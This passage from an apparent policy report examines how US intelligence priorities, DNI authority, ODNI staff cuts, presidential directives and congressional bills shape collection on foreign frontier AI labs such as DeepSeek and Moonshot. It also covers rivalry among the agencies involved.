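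In April the team intercepts an email in which a lab employee complains about "the new cards in the south". An analyst has to work out whether the cards are Nvidia's or Huawei's and whether the lab uses them for training, so she asks the team for the cluster's electricity contract. Someone may look for it that afternoon if the two offices know each other; otherwise the request joins the queue as a new requirement with its own code. Meanwhile an analyst at another agency reads the same email and concludes that the cards run the lab's existing model for customers. The two analysts spend three weeks agreeing on a sentence. They write that the lab probably has several thousand restricted chips, and that they have low confidence it used them to train the new model.

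The report reaches Commerce in late June, after the lab has released the model. The official must read it in a secure room and can't quote it in a public rule. The report also answers the February version of the question better than the January one. If the official sends no comments, the agency may assume Commerce was satisfied.

Nobody in this chain refused the request or did anything unreasonable. A senior official who asked in May whether the agencies were working on Chinese AI would have heard that they were, and that would have been true.

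### Why a high rank moves little by itself

Ranking a subject shows agencies how important it is but doesn't give them staff or money to cover it. Under NSM-12, the president's list "should inform" budgets and staffing. ICD 204 requires agency heads to make sure that the ranking informs how they plan, spend, and assign collectors and analysts. An agency head could consider the ranking, conclude that no linguists needed to be reassigned, and claim to have complied. This matters for foreign AI because the White House memorandum of June 2026 directs the DNI to "prioritize" the subject, which in this system means at least giving it a higher rank.

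New money arrives slowly. During 2026, agencies drew up most of their budgets for the 2028 fiscal year, which starts in October 2027. If the DNI moved foreign AI up the ranking in the summer of 2026, an agency that asked for more analysts through the normal budget could not pay them until more than a year later. It would then have to find people who understood how labs train models, compete with those labs' salaries, and wait for security clearances.

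In the meantime the agency can only take people from other subjects, each with its own rank and readers. ICD 204 invites agency heads to recommend "areas for de-emphasis", but it doesn't require them to demote one topic whenever they promote another. An official who demotes a topic will also get the blame if something goes wrong there. If officials keep adding topics to the top of the ranking and rarely remove any, a high rank means less each year.

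ODNI's way of measuring results can hide the problem. Agencies file their reports in a shared repository, the Library of National Intelligence, which ODNI uses to track how well they respond to each priority. The DNI then reports to the president once a year. The code on an agency's report shows its subject, but not whether the report answered anyone's question. Twelve reports on rumoured chip shipments to the same lab would make coverage look good even if none established how the lab trained its model. The directive doesn't prevent ODNI from judging quality as well, but that takes evaluators who know the subject.

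A high rank still helps. A manager who already wants to work on Chinese labs can use it to justify the time and expense, while the first collection manager to see a low-ranked question may turn it down. Rank helps most when an agency already has suitable people and sources and only has to choose between two uses for them. Foreign frontier AI is a newer subject, so agencies have had less time to develop those people and sources.

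Urgent requests weaken the ranking further. A national security adviser might want to know by tomorrow morning whether a foreign leader is ill. A phone call from the White House is enough to make an analyst put aside a half-finished study of Chinese data centres, even though the matrix hasn't changed. Mark Lowenthal, a former senior CIA official who wrote a standard textbook on intelligence, calls this "the tyranny of the ad hocs". Each interruption may be justified, but the work that suffers is nearly always the long study with no deadline.

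Urgent requests can also be about AI. After the DeepSeek shock of January 2025, officials presumably wanted answers about the company within days. Officials learn about the lab they have just heard of from this hurried work, but to notice the next one, someone has to keep reading papers and tracking servers in months when nobody at the White House is asking.

### What the DNI can order

On paper, the DNI has strong power to direct collection. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981 and later presidents have amended, is the main presidential order on who does what in US intelligence. ICD 204 summarises the order as giving the DNI power to set requirements and priorities, direct the tasking of national intelligence, and settle conflicts over which targets the agencies' collectors should cover. The DNI could therefore tell the NSA to put questions about Chinese labs' chips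 ahead of another set of questions. But the president can direct otherwise, and the defense secretary can task collectors under arrangements that the secretary and the DNI have both approved.

But the DNI doesn't run the NSA. Sixteen of the 18 elements belong to cabinet departments, and their staff work for a secretary who also needs them for other work. Congress created the DNI in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, after the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001. Until then, the CIA director had also led the whole community. The act separated the two jobs, which left the DNI without an agency of collectors and analysts to command directly.

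The 2004 law also protects the departments. Duncan Hunter, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, held up the bill because he feared that a DNI could come between troops in battle and the satellites they relied on. Congress settled the dispute with section 1018, which requires the president to issue guidelines for using the DNI's powers in a way that "respects and does not abrogate" the legal responsibilities of department heads.

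Section 1018 doesn't specify which orders from a DNI would go too far, so it mainly gives departments grounds to object. President Bush added a procedure for these objections to Executive Order 12333 in 2008. Agencies must carry out the DNI's directives, but a department head who believes one violates section 1018 can take the matter to the DNI, the NSC or the president. Few DNIs would want to use a meeting with the president to argue about a matter as small as twenty linguists, and a secretary who knows this can resist without filing an objection.

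The DNI has some say over who leads the agencies. For example, the defense secretary needs the DNI's agreement to recommend someone to run the NSA. But the DNI can't dismiss the NSA director for neglecting Chinese AI.

Control of the money is also divided. The DNI puts together the budget of the National Intelligence Program, which pays for intelligence that serves the government as a whole. The defense secretary controls the Military Intelligence Program, which pays for intelligence that serves military operations, and the DNI only helps prepare its budget. In the 2024 fiscal year, Congress gave the national program $76.5 billion and the military one $29.8 billion. But most of the national program's money goes to agencies inside the Pentagon, whose own financial officers pay it out. Congress evidently saw that they might not cooperate, because the U.S. Code requires a DNI who learns that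 a department's comptroller has broken the law in handling the money to tell the president and Congress within 15 days.

Once Congress has approved the money, the DNI can move only a little of it. The 2004 law lets the DNI shift funds within the national program to a higher-priority activity, after consulting the affected agencies and with the approval of the White House budget office. Unless the department or agency losing the money consents, the DNI must take less than $150 million from it in a year, and less than 5% of what it receives from the program. A team of 50 specialists on Chinese AI might cost $20 million a year, so this limit wouldn't stop a DNI who wanted one. Finding the specialists would be harder than finding the money. The DNI can transfer staff between agencies for up to two years, but needs the budget office's approval and must follow procedures worked out with the agencies.

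The law therefore gives a determined DNI enough power to start a modest effort on foreign AI, but not enough to make a large and lasting change against a cabinet secretary's wishes unless the president steps in.

### Blair, Panetta and the limits of rank

A dispute in 2009 showed how little power the DNI's formal seniority can carry. In May of that year Dennis Blair, President Obama's first DNI, issued a directive claiming the right to choose his own senior representative in each foreign country. The CIA's station chiefs, who run its offices abroad, had always filled this role. Blair expected to keep them in most countries, but he thought an NSA officer might sometimes be the better choice where US intelligence work consisted mainly of intercepting communications.

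Leon Panetta, the CIA director and Blair's subordinate under the 2004 law, told his staff to disregard the directive. CIA officers argued that foreign spy services would no longer know whom to deal with if the station chief didn't speak for all of American intelligence. The two men took the dispute to the White House, which ruled in the CIA's favour in November. Blair resigned the following May, after other disagreements with the administration.

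Blair had issued a written order on a question that seemed to fall within his job, and six months later he had lost. His case is an imperfect guide to what would happen with foreign AI, because he had challenged one of the CIA's most valued privileges, whereas ranking Chinese labs higher would take away nobody's title. Agencies would have less reason to fight the new ranking openly, but they could accept it and still change very little.

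By July 2026, influence had shifted further from the DNI's office to the CIA. In *Trump's new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil*, Lillis, Holmes and colleagues describe an argument between Ratcliffe and Bill Pulte, the acting DNI, who wanted to black out less of the text in documents about foreign interference in the 2020 election. According to four sources, both men raised their voices, and Pulte backed down and began to defer to Ratcliffe. Pulte was a housing official with no national security background who held the job for 40 days, so his deference may reflect his own weak position more than the office's. But Lillis and colleagues report that Ratcliffe was already acting as the president's top intelligence adviser, a role that by law belongs to the DNI.

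### ODNI at the end of 2026

Jay Clayton has led ODNI since 3 August 2026, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). He is a corporate lawyer and former federal prosecutor with little experience of intelligence, and he took over an office that had lost almost half its staff in 18 months.

Tulsi Gabbard, the first DNI of President Trump's second term, announced the largest cuts, called "ODNI 2.0", in August 2025. ABC News' *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%* reported that officials expected to save more than $700 million a year and return the office to its core work of integrating and overseeing the agencies. The workforce fell from about 2,000 in January 2025 to about 1,300 by the time she left in June 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since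 June 1* (2026). Pulte then cut further, and figures the administration gave Congress in July showed a loss of about 200 people since the start of June, which would leave roughly 1,100.

The final number of people removed is uncertain. On 28 July Pulte announced a fifth round of dismissals and said he had removed about 30% of the staff in total. If he was counting from 1,300, that would be about 390 people, nearly twice the figure Congress had received the week before. The last round may account for part of the difference, or Pulte may have calculated the percentage from a different staff total. The size of the workforce is classified, and a spokeswoman for the Senate Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat said Pulte had not provided the information needed to check his claim.

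The head count also overstates the loss to American intelligence as a whole, because much of ODNI's staff is on loan from the CIA and other agencies. CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026) reported that ODNI dismissed six people and returned 45 in Pulte's first days. An analyst who returns to the CIA can keep studying China there. Members of both parties had also long agreed that the office was too big. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed a limit of 650 full-time employees, according to MeriTalk.

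For an order on foreign AI, though, it matters where the staff work. The CIA has its own analysts and its own mission. ODNI staff maintain the ranking, notice when two agencies have both ignored a question, and check whether anyone answered it. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* that the reductions had reached this kind of work and that a senior official was on leave. Mike Casey, who used to run ODNI's counterintelligence office, told Lillis and colleagues that the administration had "just fired people" without rethinking what the office does.

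The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the June cuts had little effect on the National Counterterrorism Center, the largest part of ODNI. The rest of the office must therefore have lost a larger share than the overall figures suggest.

The National Intelligence Council, which writes the intelligence community's joint assessments, did much worse. By July, about 20 of its people had left or lost their posts, including the senior officers in charge of analysis on China, Russia and Europe. Agencies would normally use the council to settle a disagreement over what a Chinese lab trained its model on. The 2007 version of ICD 204 also made the council responsible for identifying long-term issues that deserved a place among the national priorities, but the current version doesn't.

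ODNI has also lost its main forecasting unit, the council's Strategic Futures Group, which Gabbard's 2025 plan closed. The group wrote *Global Trends*, a public report that appeared every four years and looked about two decades ahead. The plan also called for cuts to the centre that pools intelligence on cyber threats. It is less clear what remains of ODNI's other technology staff. The administration had not published a breakdown of the 2026 cuts by late July, and press accounts concentrate on the council and the counterterrorism centre. Those accounts don't mention the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the arm of ODNI that pays outside researchers to work on problems such as machine translation and forecasting. IARPA wouldn't fill the gap in any case, because it develops tools and methods and doesn't report on foreign labs.

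Clayton has started to reverse some of this. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) relays a New York Times report that he wants ODNI to return to its "traditional" functions, including coordinating the 18 agencies. He has removed a team that Gabbard set up to declassify old files, dismissed several officials and appointed a new chief operating officer. In November NBC News reported that he was asking some former staff to come back. The effort has so far focused on people on loan from other agencies whom ODNI had sent back, according to the passage quoted in *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026). These officers know the work, but some may refuse to return. In July a US official told Lillis and colleagues that ODNI had gone from a posting people wanted to one they avoided.

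Clayton has an advantage that Blair lacked, because he is also the White House's AI czar. Duster (2026), in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, reports that he leads what President Trump calls the "Super Intelligence Force", which coordinates the government's dealings with AI. An agency head who might ignore a DNI's ranking would be less likely to ignore the official in charge of the president's AI policy. But the second job also takes up his time, and much of the work concerns American companies. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, found that by October Clayton had earned mostly positive reviews in Washington for running the administration's AI task force, which focused on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

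## Orders on foreign AI issued since 2024

Clayton inherited several written instructions on foreign AI, which President Biden, President Trump and Congress issued between October 2024 and June 2026. Congress is drafting more. An official who receives one needs to know what to collect, which organisation leads, when the work is due, what document to write, who will read it and who will pay. If an instruction leaves any of these points open, a more junior official has to settle it, usually without the authority to make other agencies agree.

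### A priority aimed at spies and thieves

President Biden ordered a review of intelligence priorities in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. Staff at the National Security Council and ODNI had 90 days from 24 October 2024 to review the president's list and the DNI's ranking and recommend changes. Biden's order was more specific about procedure than Trump's later instructions on foreign AI, which don't mention either list.

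But the review's changes were supposed to improve "identification and assessment of foreign intelligence threats to the United States AI ecosystem" and to closely related industries such as chip-making. The memorandum's examples of such threats were research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and hacking. The review wasn't about how fast foreign labs were progressing. Bloomberg Government's *White House Tasks US Intel Agencies With Hunting Down AI Theft* (2024) also reported that day that the new priority was competitors' operations against the American AI sector.

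This priority would clearly have covered a Chinese hacker inside OpenAI's network, but it would have covered DeepSeek's work on V3 only if analysts suspected the company of stealing American technology. Agencies could still have followed DeepSeek under another entry in the secret ranking, but NSM-25 gave them no new reason to.

Other parts of the memorandum came closer to the question of who was ahead, but they gave the work to economists. Biden asked the chair of his Council of Economic Advisers to analyse the market for AI talent in the United States and overseas. He asked the director of the National Economic Council to coordinate an assessment of American AI companies' competitive advantage and the risks to it, which could cover chips, capital, skilled workers and computing power. Both had 180 days. The second study needed facts about Chinese labs to compare American companies with their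 competitors, but the paragraph ordering it didn't tell the intelligence agencies to supply those facts.

The 90 days for the priorities review ended on 22 January 2025, two days after President Trump took office and DeepSeek released R1. Biden's staff had to finish the review before they left or pass it to successors who hadn't ordered it. Neither administration has said publicly what happened to the review. Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had called for NSM-25 but left the memorandum in force for another 16 months. Officials probably had little incentive during that time to show progress on a Biden directive.

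NSM-25 also had a classified annex, which dealt partly with countering adversaries' use of AI. The annex could have contained instructions on foreign labs, but the public description refers to how adversaries use AI, which is a different subject from a lab's progress in building it.

### A recommendation to five organisations

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 focused on the labs themselves. One item, as recorded in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, is to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that may affect national security (AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025)). The word "frontier" narrows the task to a small number of developers, and "projects" includes models still in training. An analyst could start work from this instruction more easily than from anything in NSM-25.

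The plan assigns the work jointly to the intelligence community, the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office. The combination makes sense because the Energy Department runs laboratories with large supercomputers and people who understand them, CAISI tests models, and the intelligence agencies have secret sources. But the work would be hard to manage, because the plan doesn't put any of the five in charge and the intelligence community alone consists of 18 separate organisations.

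The plan is more specific in the item just before it, which tells the Defense Department, in coordination with ODNI, to regularly update joint assessments of how far the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI in their national security establishments. That item names a lead agency, a document and a rough schedule, but it covers a different subject. The assessments would include a Chinese army unit that starts using a two-year-old model, but not Moonshot's next model until a military or intelligence service uses it.

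Both items are listed under "Recommended Policy Actions" in a chapter about getting Americans to adopt AI. An agency could have ignored them without violating an order. The plan set no deadline for the intelligence on foreign labs and provided no funding for it.

A third recommendation in the plan has led to more visible progress. It was for the Commerce Department, through CAISI, to study leading Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and to publish the results as appropriate. CAISI has since published evaluations of Chinese models, although those of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were mainly about ability. Naming a single organisation and a kind of document it could write helped, but testing released models is also an easier job, so the clearer wording doesn't fully explain the progress.

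### What Congress required in 2025

U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), dated 18 December, includes that year's intelligence authorization act, which sets rules and spending limits for the intelligence agencies. Section 6623 gave the DNI 60 days to develop a strategy for coordinating intelligence on "critical and emerging technologies", from collection to distribution. The strategy also had to cover sharing that intelligence with departments responsible for regulation, research, public health, export controls and financial measures. The DNI then had 30 days to send Congress a copy, so both steps should have been complete by 18 March 2026.

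This section is meant for readers like a Commerce official who wants to know about a lab's chips. However, it doesn't mention AI. The strategy it requires covers all new technologies, so the DNI could comply without discussing any foreign lab. The document that Congress receives is also about how agencies will work together, so it needn't contain any findings about China.

Two other sections set a deadline of 16 June 2026. One required the DNI to appoint a mission manager for all intelligence collection on China, a post that lasts until the end of 2030. The manager could notice if the NSA and the CIA had each left a question about Moonshot to the other. The other section required the DNI to give Congress a list of Chinese businesses, universities and other bodies that support the Chinese military, and to update it in each of the next two years. An AI lab that sells to the army belongs on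 that list, which would show Congress who the lab's customers are but not how good its models are.

Congress was much more demanding about biotechnology, and the AI part of the act has no similar requirements for foreign labs. The act gives the DNI a year to produce a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most authoritative joint assessment, of China's advances in biotechnology. It requires ODNI, the CIA, the NSA and three other bodies to choose a senior official for the field within 90 days. By the same deadline, the DNI must count the people in each agency working on biological threats and plan how to recruit more. Six months after completing that plan, the DNI must direct money and staff towards it.

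The estimate is due on 18 December 2026, and it may also cover any important field of science or technology that the DNI considers related. Clayton could argue that AI qualifies, since biologists use it to design proteins. But a chapter on AI in a study of biotechnology would probably focus on biology and include little on chips or unreleased general-purpose models.

Most of the act's AI provisions concern American companies and the agencies' own computers. It orders the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft. It also bans DeepSeek's application from the agencies' systems, a measure that Tech Policy Press's *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* picked out from more than 3,000 pages of law. The ban has exceptions for research and national security, so analysts can still study the company's products. While removing old reporting requirements, Congress also repealed a fiscal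 year 2022 provision on "trends in technologies of strategic importance". Going by its title, that provision would have been a natural place for a regular report on foreign AI.

The public text doesn't show everything Congress ordered. The funding amounts for each activity are in a secret schedule, which has the status of law according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*. The statement also requires the executive branch to follow all the directions in the committee's report. Congress could therefore have funded a team on Chinese AI without disclosing it publicly.

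### The order of June 2026

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, replacing NSM-25. Section 4(e) turned the Action Plan's advice into an order and put the DNI in charge of carrying it out in coordination with the other agencies. Under the White House text, the DNI "shall prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies".

Section 4(e) of the memorandum covers much more than frontier labs, and it doesn't use the word "frontier", which appears elsewhere in the document. It covers the whole "AI technology stack", which the memorandum defines as everything from chips, servers and data-centre storage to data labelling, models, security measures and applications. It also covers how foreigners use AI, and their AI laws and policies. A final clause limits all this, or perhaps only the last part, to what threatens America's security, economy or competitiveness. An agency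 could therefore claim to be carrying out the order by studying Chinese surveillance cameras, or even European AI rules that hurt American companies.

This breadth has some advantages. A lab's progress depends on its chips, data and electricity supply, and an order limited to "frontier projects" might have left out the Thai data centre where Moonshot reportedly used Nvidia chips. But if every part of foreign AI is a priority, collection managers still have to decide, without guidance from section 4(e), whether an unreleased model matters more than a camera factory.

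The public text of section 4(e) sets no deadline for this work and doesn't require a report from the DNI, although most of the memorandum has strict deadlines. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a "cascade of timed directives". Four paragraphs have 90-day deadlines, which fell on 3 September, and seven have 120-day deadlines, which fell on 3 October. They cover subjects such as purchasing rules, a plan for secure computing centres and an AI curriculum for staff. Paragraphs on the Energy Department's AI work, special hiring and research into reliable AI also have no deadlines.

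A reasonable explanation is that buying rules can be finished by October, while collection on foreign labs never ends. But the president could have asked for a first assessment, or for a list of questions the agencies couldn't answer, without implying that the work would then stop. Biden had set a date for reviewing the priorities, which are just as permanent.

Section 4(e) names only allies as recipients of the DNI's findings. It tells the secretary of state to develop a strategy for working with them and to share the findings as appropriate, again without a deadline. Trump didn't include the commerce secretary among the memorandum's 15 addressees, although Biden had included the post in NSM-25. Commerce writes the chip rules and houses CAISI, which the Action Plan had named as one of its five collaborators. The DNI can still send reports to Commerce, and section 6623 of the 2026 act supports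 this, but Commerce officials can't cite NSPM-11 as a commitment to give them intelligence.

Section 4(e) provides no funding, and the whole memorandum is subject to congressional appropriations. Two other provisions could help with staffing. The memorandum directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists, and it orders a "strategic reserve" of outside experts whom the government can call on when needed. A reserve member who had trained large models could help an analyst read a Chinese lab's technical report. But the memorandum doesn't assign anyone to work on foreign labs, so that person could instead be put to work on the agencies' own AI systems.

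The classified annex, which was due on 3 September, could contain more specific orders. The public text describes its subject only as "sensitive national security issues". Officials who wanted to name particular Chinese labs, set dates for reports on them or divide the work between the NSA and the CIA would have had good reason to do so there. NSPM-11 also cancelled the "associated guidance" for NSM-25, which may have included Biden's annex. If so, the agencies could have spent up to three months without secret instructions from either president. Clayton had been in office for only a month when the new annex fell due.

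Other recent presidential orders add little. Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for assessing the hacking ability of frontier models, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). Trump doesn't appear to have issued a later public order that sets a deadline for section 4(e) or requires a report.

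### The bills for 2027

Both intelligence committees have approved bills for the 2027 fiscal year, but neither is law. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) by 14 votes to 3 on 20 May, two weeks before NSPM-11. Section 709 would make the DNI assess the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses an export of advanced AI chips, chip-making equipment or American model weights, or before the United States joins an AI agreement with a foreign government. The National Intelligence Council would prepare the assessments for the president and the intelligence committees.

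An assessment would have to cover ten subjects, including any suspected transfers of AI technology to China and the effect of further leaks on America's lead over China and Russia in frontier AI. The council couldn't judge that effect without an up-to-date estimate of how good Chinese labs are. Section 709 would therefore create a steady demand for such estimates to inform decisions that officials have to make anyway.

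As written, the section might require too many studies. It sets no minimum size for an export, so a small shipment of chips would seem to need the same ten-part study as a large one, and the depleted council would struggle to write hundreds of them. The 90-day wait is also half of Moonshot's usual interval between major models, so the estimate of Chinese progress could be out of date before the chips left the country. Limiting the rule to large shipments would solve much of the first problem.

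Most of the Senate bill's other AI sections concern the agencies' own use of AI or the protection of American developers. One would have the NSA share intelligence with AI companies about foreign attempts to exploit their systems. Another would require a report to Congress every 180 days until October 2032 on new ways the agencies plan to use AI. The bill does not require a similar report on foreign labs' new capabilities.

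The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) directs the DNI to report on China's activities in cislunar space, the region between the Earth and the Moon. The DNI must assess how well the agencies now collect on the subject, plan an increase in staff and collection, and list the funding each agency would need in each of the next five years. The request has no due date, but otherwise it would work for foreign AI labs almost word for word.

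The House bill has even less on foreign labs, judging by the committee's summary, although the committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, said the bill had "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race". The AI measures that the House Intelligence Committee (2026) lists would fund wider use of frontier models by the agencies, expand the role of the NSA's AI Security Center, improve the sharing of information on AI threats, and create a chief AI officer for the intelligence community. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) notes that Biden's DNI had appointed such an officer, but it's unclear whether anyone does the job now. Congress had already given this officer duties in the 2026 act, including setting standards for testing AI models, though it allowed the DNI to choose someone else to do them.

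One part of the House bill could help indirectly by requiring the DNI to tell Congress how much each agency spends on open-source intelligence and how many people work on it. These figures would give Congress some idea of how well equipped the agencies are to read what Chinese labs publish, but they wouldn't show how many of the open-source staff follow AI.

### The instructions compared

The table covers the provision in each text that comes closest to ordering intelligence on foreign AI.

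| | NSM-25 (October 2024) | AI Action Plan (July 2025) | 2026 act, section 6623 (December 2025) | NSPM-11, section 4(e) (June 2026) | Senate bill for 2027, section 709 (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to collect | Foreign intelligence threats to American AI | Foreign frontier AI projects | Critical and emerging technologies | Foreign AI of every kind, including uses and policies | Risks of a given export or agreement |
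| Who leads | NSC staff and ODNI | Nobody; five bodies collaborate | DNI | DNI | DNI, through the National Intelligence Council |
| Deadline | 90 days | None | 60 days, then 30 to inform Congress | None in public text | 90 days before each decision |
| Product | Recommended changes to priorities | None named | Strategy for coordination and sharing | None named for the DNI | Written assessment |
| Reader | Not stated | Not stated | Congress; departments such as Commerce receive the intelligence | Allies, through the State Department | President and intelligence committees |
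| Money | None stated | None stated | None in public text | None stated | None in public text |

NSM-25 focused on people who attack American labs. The Action Plan shifted the focus to the foreign labs themselves, but it dropped NSM-25's deadline and put no one in charge. NSPM-11 put someone in charge again and made the task compulsory, but it covered so much that frontier labs became one subject among many. The two provisions with dates in 2025 and 2026 came from Congress, and neither requires an assessment of what a foreign lab can do.

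A complete order could therefore take nearly all its parts from existing texts. The Action Plan best describes the subject, and NSPM-11 names a leader. The biotechnology estimate specifies a document, a date and a reader, and the request about cislunar space covers funding.

The empty row for money is the least informative in the table, because intelligence budgets are secret and a public order would rarely include a figure. Even Congress doesn't always know the amounts. According to Federal News Network, the House bill states that a "significant" amount of intelligence funding lacks proper documentation in the budget papers given to the committees. The public figures suggest a smaller central office. The 2026 act authorised about $679 million for the DNI's management account, and the Senate's bill for 2027 would authorise $568 million, about 16% less. Both texts add secret amounts to the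 account, so the real change could be smaller or larger.

### Signs of results

Some official statements since June 2026 could have resulted from section 4(e). Kratsios's July post about Moonshot's chips in Thailand covers a subject within the order. But US officials had already been investigating Chinese labs' access to chips for at least a year, so they may have learned of the servers without the order. The September advisory that named six Chinese companies for distillation better fits a different paragraph, which directs the agencies to help American developers defend themselves against distillation. The advisory came out before that paragraph's 120-day deadline.

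The classified briefings for the two House committees' November report show that officials had secret information about Chinese AI. That information could have come from new collection, old collection or tests of published models. The DNI's strategy on emerging technologies might reveal more, but the law requires the DNI to send it only to Congress.

The clearest public evidence of a gap comes from the Senate committee, whose members can read much of what the public can't. Its August report said the committee was "unaware of any formal mechanism" to ensure that a full security assessment reaches the president and Congress before an important AI export. Analysts may well have written such assessments, and officials may have read them, but the committee's complaint was that nothing guaranteed this. The committee had approved the remedy in May, before Trump signed NSPM-11, but it evidently saw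 no reason to withdraw the complaint two months after the order.

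## Rivalry between agencies over foreign AI

NSPM-11 puts the DNI in charge of intelligence on foreign AI, but its public text doesn't specify which agencies should do the work. Horizon noted that neither of the White House's June 2026 directives on AI singled out any intelligence agency apart from the NSA and the DNI's office. At least nine organisations hold part of the information officials want, and two of them, both in the Commerce Department, are outside the intelligence community.

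### Who holds which piece

Agencies don't publish their ambitions, so the last two columns of the table are inferences from their missions and recent assignments.

| Organisation | What it could contribute | Why it might want the lead | Why it might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | Human sources; analysis of China and of technology | Best placed to learn a lab's unpublished plans | Sources take years to recruit, and the lead agency gets the blame for surprises |
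| NSA | Intercepted messages; engineers who understand AI models | Intercepts may be the quickest way to trace a lab's chips | Its AI specialists already have deadlines for work on American models |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Analysis of satellite images of data centres and chip factories | A growing subject for its analysts | Images rarely show who uses a server, or for what |
| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the military's technical centres | Knowledge of how foreign armed forces use technology | The Chinese army may use commercial models | Most of a lab's work is civilian |
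| Energy Department and its laboratories | Experts on very large computers | Few agencies have comparable technical staff | NSPM-11 gives it other AI work |
| FBI | Investigations of theft and smuggling; interviews inside the United States | It already pursues the theft of American technology | It builds cases and seldom studies companies abroad |
| Treasury | Payment records; notices of American investment in Chinese AI | Secretary Scott Bessent has taken up AI | It has little experience of the subject |
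| CAISI (Commerce) | Tests of released models | It already publishes comparisons | It has no secret sources and few political allies |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce) | Export licences, shipping records, checks on foreign buyers | It needs the answers to write chip rules | It would be judging its own rules |

The CIA has the best chance of learning what a lab plans, because often only people inside the company know. In 2021 William Burns, then its director, created one centre for China and another for technology and other global issues. A Chinese AI lab is a natural subject for both, so even the CIA has to decide internally which centre takes charge.

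The military's technical centres have spent decades taking apart foreign missiles and radars that the United States gets hold of, to find out how well they work. Testing a downloaded Chinese model requires the same approach but different engineers. But these centres exist mainly to prepare American forces for foreign weapons, so they have little reason to study DeepSeek until the Chinese army uses its models.

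The Energy Department's national laboratories, which have large supercomputers, were the first places to host frontier models in classified settings, according to Horizon. Their staff run jobs on thousands of chips and could judge whether a cluster in Thailand was big enough to train Kimi K3. These experts can see secret reports through the department's own intelligence office, which is part of the US intelligence community.

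The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, has a conflict of interest. It knows which chips companies have applied to export and where they said the chips were going, so anyone investigating smuggling needs its records. But if a report found that Moonshot had obtained restricted chips, the bureau's rules would look ineffective.

CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its new name in June 2025. It is part of NIST, the government's standards agency, and can't recruit spies or order intercepts. It needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased American model, and it can usually test a Chinese model only if the company publishes the weights. It does work with the intelligence agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes TRAINS, a group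 led by CAISI that tests AI for dangers to national security. The NSA and the Energy Department were among its first members, and more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026.

### How rivalry slows an answer

An agency can protect its position without refusing to cooperate, for example by controlling who sees its reports. The agency that collects a piece of intelligence can mark it "originator controlled", which means readers need the agency's permission to pass it on. If a CIA source at DeepSeek described the company's failed training runs, wide circulation could get that person arrested, so the CIA would have good reason to show the report to very few people. The same restriction would give the CIA's analysts facts that nobody else had. It might also keep the report from an Energy Department engineer who could have seen that the source's story made no technical sense. Outsiders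 cannot easily tell whether an agency is restricting a report to protect a source or to keep an advantage over other agencies.

Agencies also compete for the president's attention. An agency that tells the president something new about Moonshot gets more credit if it does so alone, before others have had a chance to object. A joint paper takes longer, and the agencies that write it share the credit.

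Budgets can affect judgements as well as behaviour. In September 1961, after satellite photographs had ended most fears of a "missile gap", the agencies' joint estimate put the number of Soviet long-range launchers at between 10 and 25. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers of its own, argued for about 50, and its officers may have believed that figure. Similarly, an agency that wants money for a team on Chinese AI has some incentive to find Chinese AI alarming, and an office whose export rules are meant to hold China back has some incentive to find it weak.

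An agency that disagrees with a joint assessment can withhold its agreement, and in the most formal papers it can print its dissent, which gives readers useful information. But drafters who want a united text can also make the wording vaguer until every agency accepts it. For example, every agency could sign a statement that Moonshot "may have used restricted chips for AI-related work", but this would not help a Commerce official who needed to know whether the company had trained Kimi K3 on those chips.

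Questions about foreign AI can also go unanswered when agencies aren't competing. To settle the question about Moonshot, the export-control bureau might trace the servers, Treasury the payments and the NSA the messages between the company and the data centre, while Energy calculated whether the servers could have done the work. Unless someone is assigned to combine the findings, Commerce could receive four separate, accurate reports that don't settle the question. Each agency could then defend its own report if Moonshot's next model surprised the White House.

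Congress told the Director of National Intelligence to appoint a mission manager for China. That person could combine the agencies' separate reporting on Chinese AI, but also has to cover China's navy, nuclear weapons and leaders.

### The 2026 fight over testing American models

The best-documented rivalry over AI mainly concerned American models. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model capable of hacking, and withheld it from general release. Officials wanted to examine such models before companies released them, and both the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies had a claim to the job.

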